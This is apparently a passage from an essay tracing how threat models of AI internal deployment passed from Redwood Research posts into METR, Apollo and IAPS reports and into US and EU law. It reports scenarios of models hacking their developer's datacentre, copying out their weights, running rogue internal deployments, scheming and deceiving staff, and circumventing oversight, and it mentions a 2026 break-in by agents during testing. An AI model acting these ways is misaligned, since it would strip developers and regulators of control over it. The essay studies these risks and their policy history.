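The page for *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter* lists 16 later posts that link to it, not counting comments and duplicates. Fourteen date from 2024, the year before METR's essay and Apollo's report. Some are technical, while others, such as "Companies' safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI" and "Lab governance reading list", deal directly with how AI companies should behave.

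One of the 14 is Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from January 2024. Apollo cites it, so the 2022 post reached Apollo's report indirectly. Besides the link, the content matches. The January post's examples of an unacceptable outcome are a model copying its weights out of the company and a model hacking the company's datacentre, the same two that Shlegeris had settled on after writing the 2022 post.

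In June 2024, Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, by Shlegeris, defined a "rogue deployment" as one in which the developer's safety measures are absent. The term covers both external deployments, where the model runs on computers the developer does not control, and internal ones, where it runs unmonitored in the developer's own datacentre. An AI, an employee or an outside hacker could start one. Shlegeris wrote that the ideas were not very original to him and that many of the examples came from other people.

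The term then moved into policy writing. In July 2025 an IAPS report warned of "internal rogue deployment", meaning that an AI makes rogue copies of itself on company servers, and listed "self-exfiltration" as a separate danger. METR used "rogue deployment" in its 2026 report on the agents inside four AI companies. Shlegeris had already distinguished between an AI taking over from within and getting out, in comments on his 2022 post and again in his 2024 post. The shared distinction and name are stronger evidence of influence than a shared worry about hacking, because other people would be less likely to arrive at both independently.

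Later work also drew on sources other than his posts. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, from April 2025, describes agents that plant malware in a developer's systems and scale up harmful capabilities on its servers. It credits the idea of an "unauthorized internal deployment" to a 2024 paper by Benton and colleagues.

The word "scheming" spread even further. Redwood's January 2024 post traces it to a text Cotra wrote in 2021 and to Carlsmith's 2023 study. Apollo used it in 2025, and that September two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill under which government evaluators would look for "scheming behavior". However, a word is easier to trace than an idea, and legislators can use the word without having read any of the arguments for expecting such behaviour.

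### Which arguments were new

| Later argument | Made by | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| An AI could take control of its developer's computers | Stix and colleagues | Shlegeris, 2022, with credit to Shulman |
| AI research done by AI could speed itself up inside a company | Stix and colleagues | Good, 1965; Karnofsky, 2021; Cotra, 2022 |
| A misaligned model could do harm during training | METR | Branwen, 2022 |
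| A model is a danger even in storage, because of theft | METR | Karnofsky, 2022; Anthropic's policy, 2023 |
| Companies should test a model before using it internally | METR | "Model evaluation for extreme risks", 2023 |
| A few people could gain power by using AI in secret | METR, Stix and colleagues | Tegmark's tale, 2017 |
| The public should know about risks from unreleased models | METR | No close match |
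| Laws may fail to cover internal use | Stix and colleagues | No close match |

Some of these matches are weak evidence of influence. Security engineers worried about stolen root access and stolen files long before anyone wrote about AI takeover, so a policy writer could have got either idea from them. The idea that the model itself might do the stealing, while doing work the company had assigned to it, is more distinctive. Shlegeris, Cotra and Shulman had all worked it out in detail by June 2023.

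Between 2021 and 2023, writers paid much less attention to the danger from powerful people. In most of their stories, an AI deceives the company's staff, who would have stopped it if they had understood. METR argued that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI, even if the AI does exactly what they ask. Tegmark's Omega Team does this, and Shlegeris mentioned in 2024 that a company's senior leaders might run a model without authorisation in a power struggle. The concern therefore predates 2025, when it became a main argument in this debate. Solving alignment would not remove the danger and might make a secret AI more useful to the people who control it.

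METR also argued that the public had a right to know. Its example was an image generator without safeguards that can produce convincing photographs of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be suspicious of photographs, even if the company never releases it. Karnofsky's imagined agency, by contrast, would have been selective about what it shared.

Comparisons with other industries predate the newer papers, as Karnofsky's agency and Anthropic's safety levels show. The newer papers use them to argue that a regulator can oversee a product before it is sold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that in the United States, nuclear inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies send regulators detailed trial plans before testing begins.

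The clearest addition in the later work is legal analysis. *Internal Deployment Gaps* examines how four sets of rules, enacted or proposed, would apply to a system that never leaves the company. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, for instance, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and the bill provides for enforcement only once a system is released externally. Finding such a gap requires reading the bill, though a takeover story can show why the gap would be dangerous.

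### The people in both groups

Cotra joined METR in January 2026 to lead the writing of its report on companies' internal agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names her and Hjalmar Wijk as the report's leaders. One of the best-known authors of 2022 therefore helped lead the most detailed study of the danger she had imagined. But her move came a year after METR's essay and nine months after Apollo's report, so it cannot explain either.

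Earlier contacts between the writers might show some influence. The Redwood Research post of January 2024 thanks Cotra, Shulman, Christiano, Carlsmith and even Habryka, who had criticised the 2022 post, for feedback or other discussion. It also thanks Beth Barnes, who was by then at METR. So a year before METR published its essay, Barnes had been in discussion with people who were developing Shlegeris's ideas. Delaney and colleagues thank Kokotajlo in their acknowledgements, and he and Christiano had helped to write "Model evaluation for extreme risks".

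In a group this small, an idea can spread through conversation without being cited. But acknowledgements do not record what anyone said. They also make it harder to identify one text as the source, because Shlegeris got his main example from Shulman, and Cotra commented on a draft of Shlegeris's post a month before she published her own scenario.

### Other explanations

Perhaps policy writers became concerned simply because companies were using their own models much more. *Internal Deployment Gaps* reports Amodei's 2025 statement that AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's code, and his remark that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". The importance of such a system is clear without a takeover story. Growing use probably explains much of the increase in attention, but it explains less about what the first papers said, since Stix and colleagues were mainly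 concerned with future systems that might match or surpass human intelligence by 2030. GPT-4 had also helped OpenAI's programmers before its launch in 2023, without prompting comparable policy work at the time. The earlier writing offered an account of what might go wrong, and growing use made that danger seem closer.

Longer waits before release explain the later concern less well, because the known waits have not grown steadily. The wait for GPT-4 was six months. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues can document only three weeks of outside testing, although OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. Policy writers had more reason to worry about future waits, since companies might keep their best research models from competitors and never release some models at all. Delaney and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence,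 the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, as an example.

New laws prompted a different kind of work, because companies and officials need to know whether a law that regulates "deployment" covers use by a company's own staff. This question arose with the European Union's AI Act in 2024, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) is devoted to it. California's law of September 2025 and New York's of December, which have nearly identical wording, require developers to report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to help companies produce these reports. But METR's essay and Apollo's first report came out before either state law, so the state laws cannot have started the discussion.

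The safety researchers may have influenced the laws too. California's law covers the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and companies following the EU's Code of Practice are meant to guard against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Neither phrase is likely to have come from ordinary product law. But the wording does not show whose work the drafters had read, and by 2025 they could have found the same ideas in the AI companies' own policies.

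Since July 2026, the concern has also had a real example, the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) took it as proof that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing, before release. The break-in came too late to influence the papers of 2025, but it gave legislators a reason to act that did not depend on any thought experiment. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the outside report on the agents' behaviour with a third author, had both commented on a draft of Shlegeris's post in 2022.
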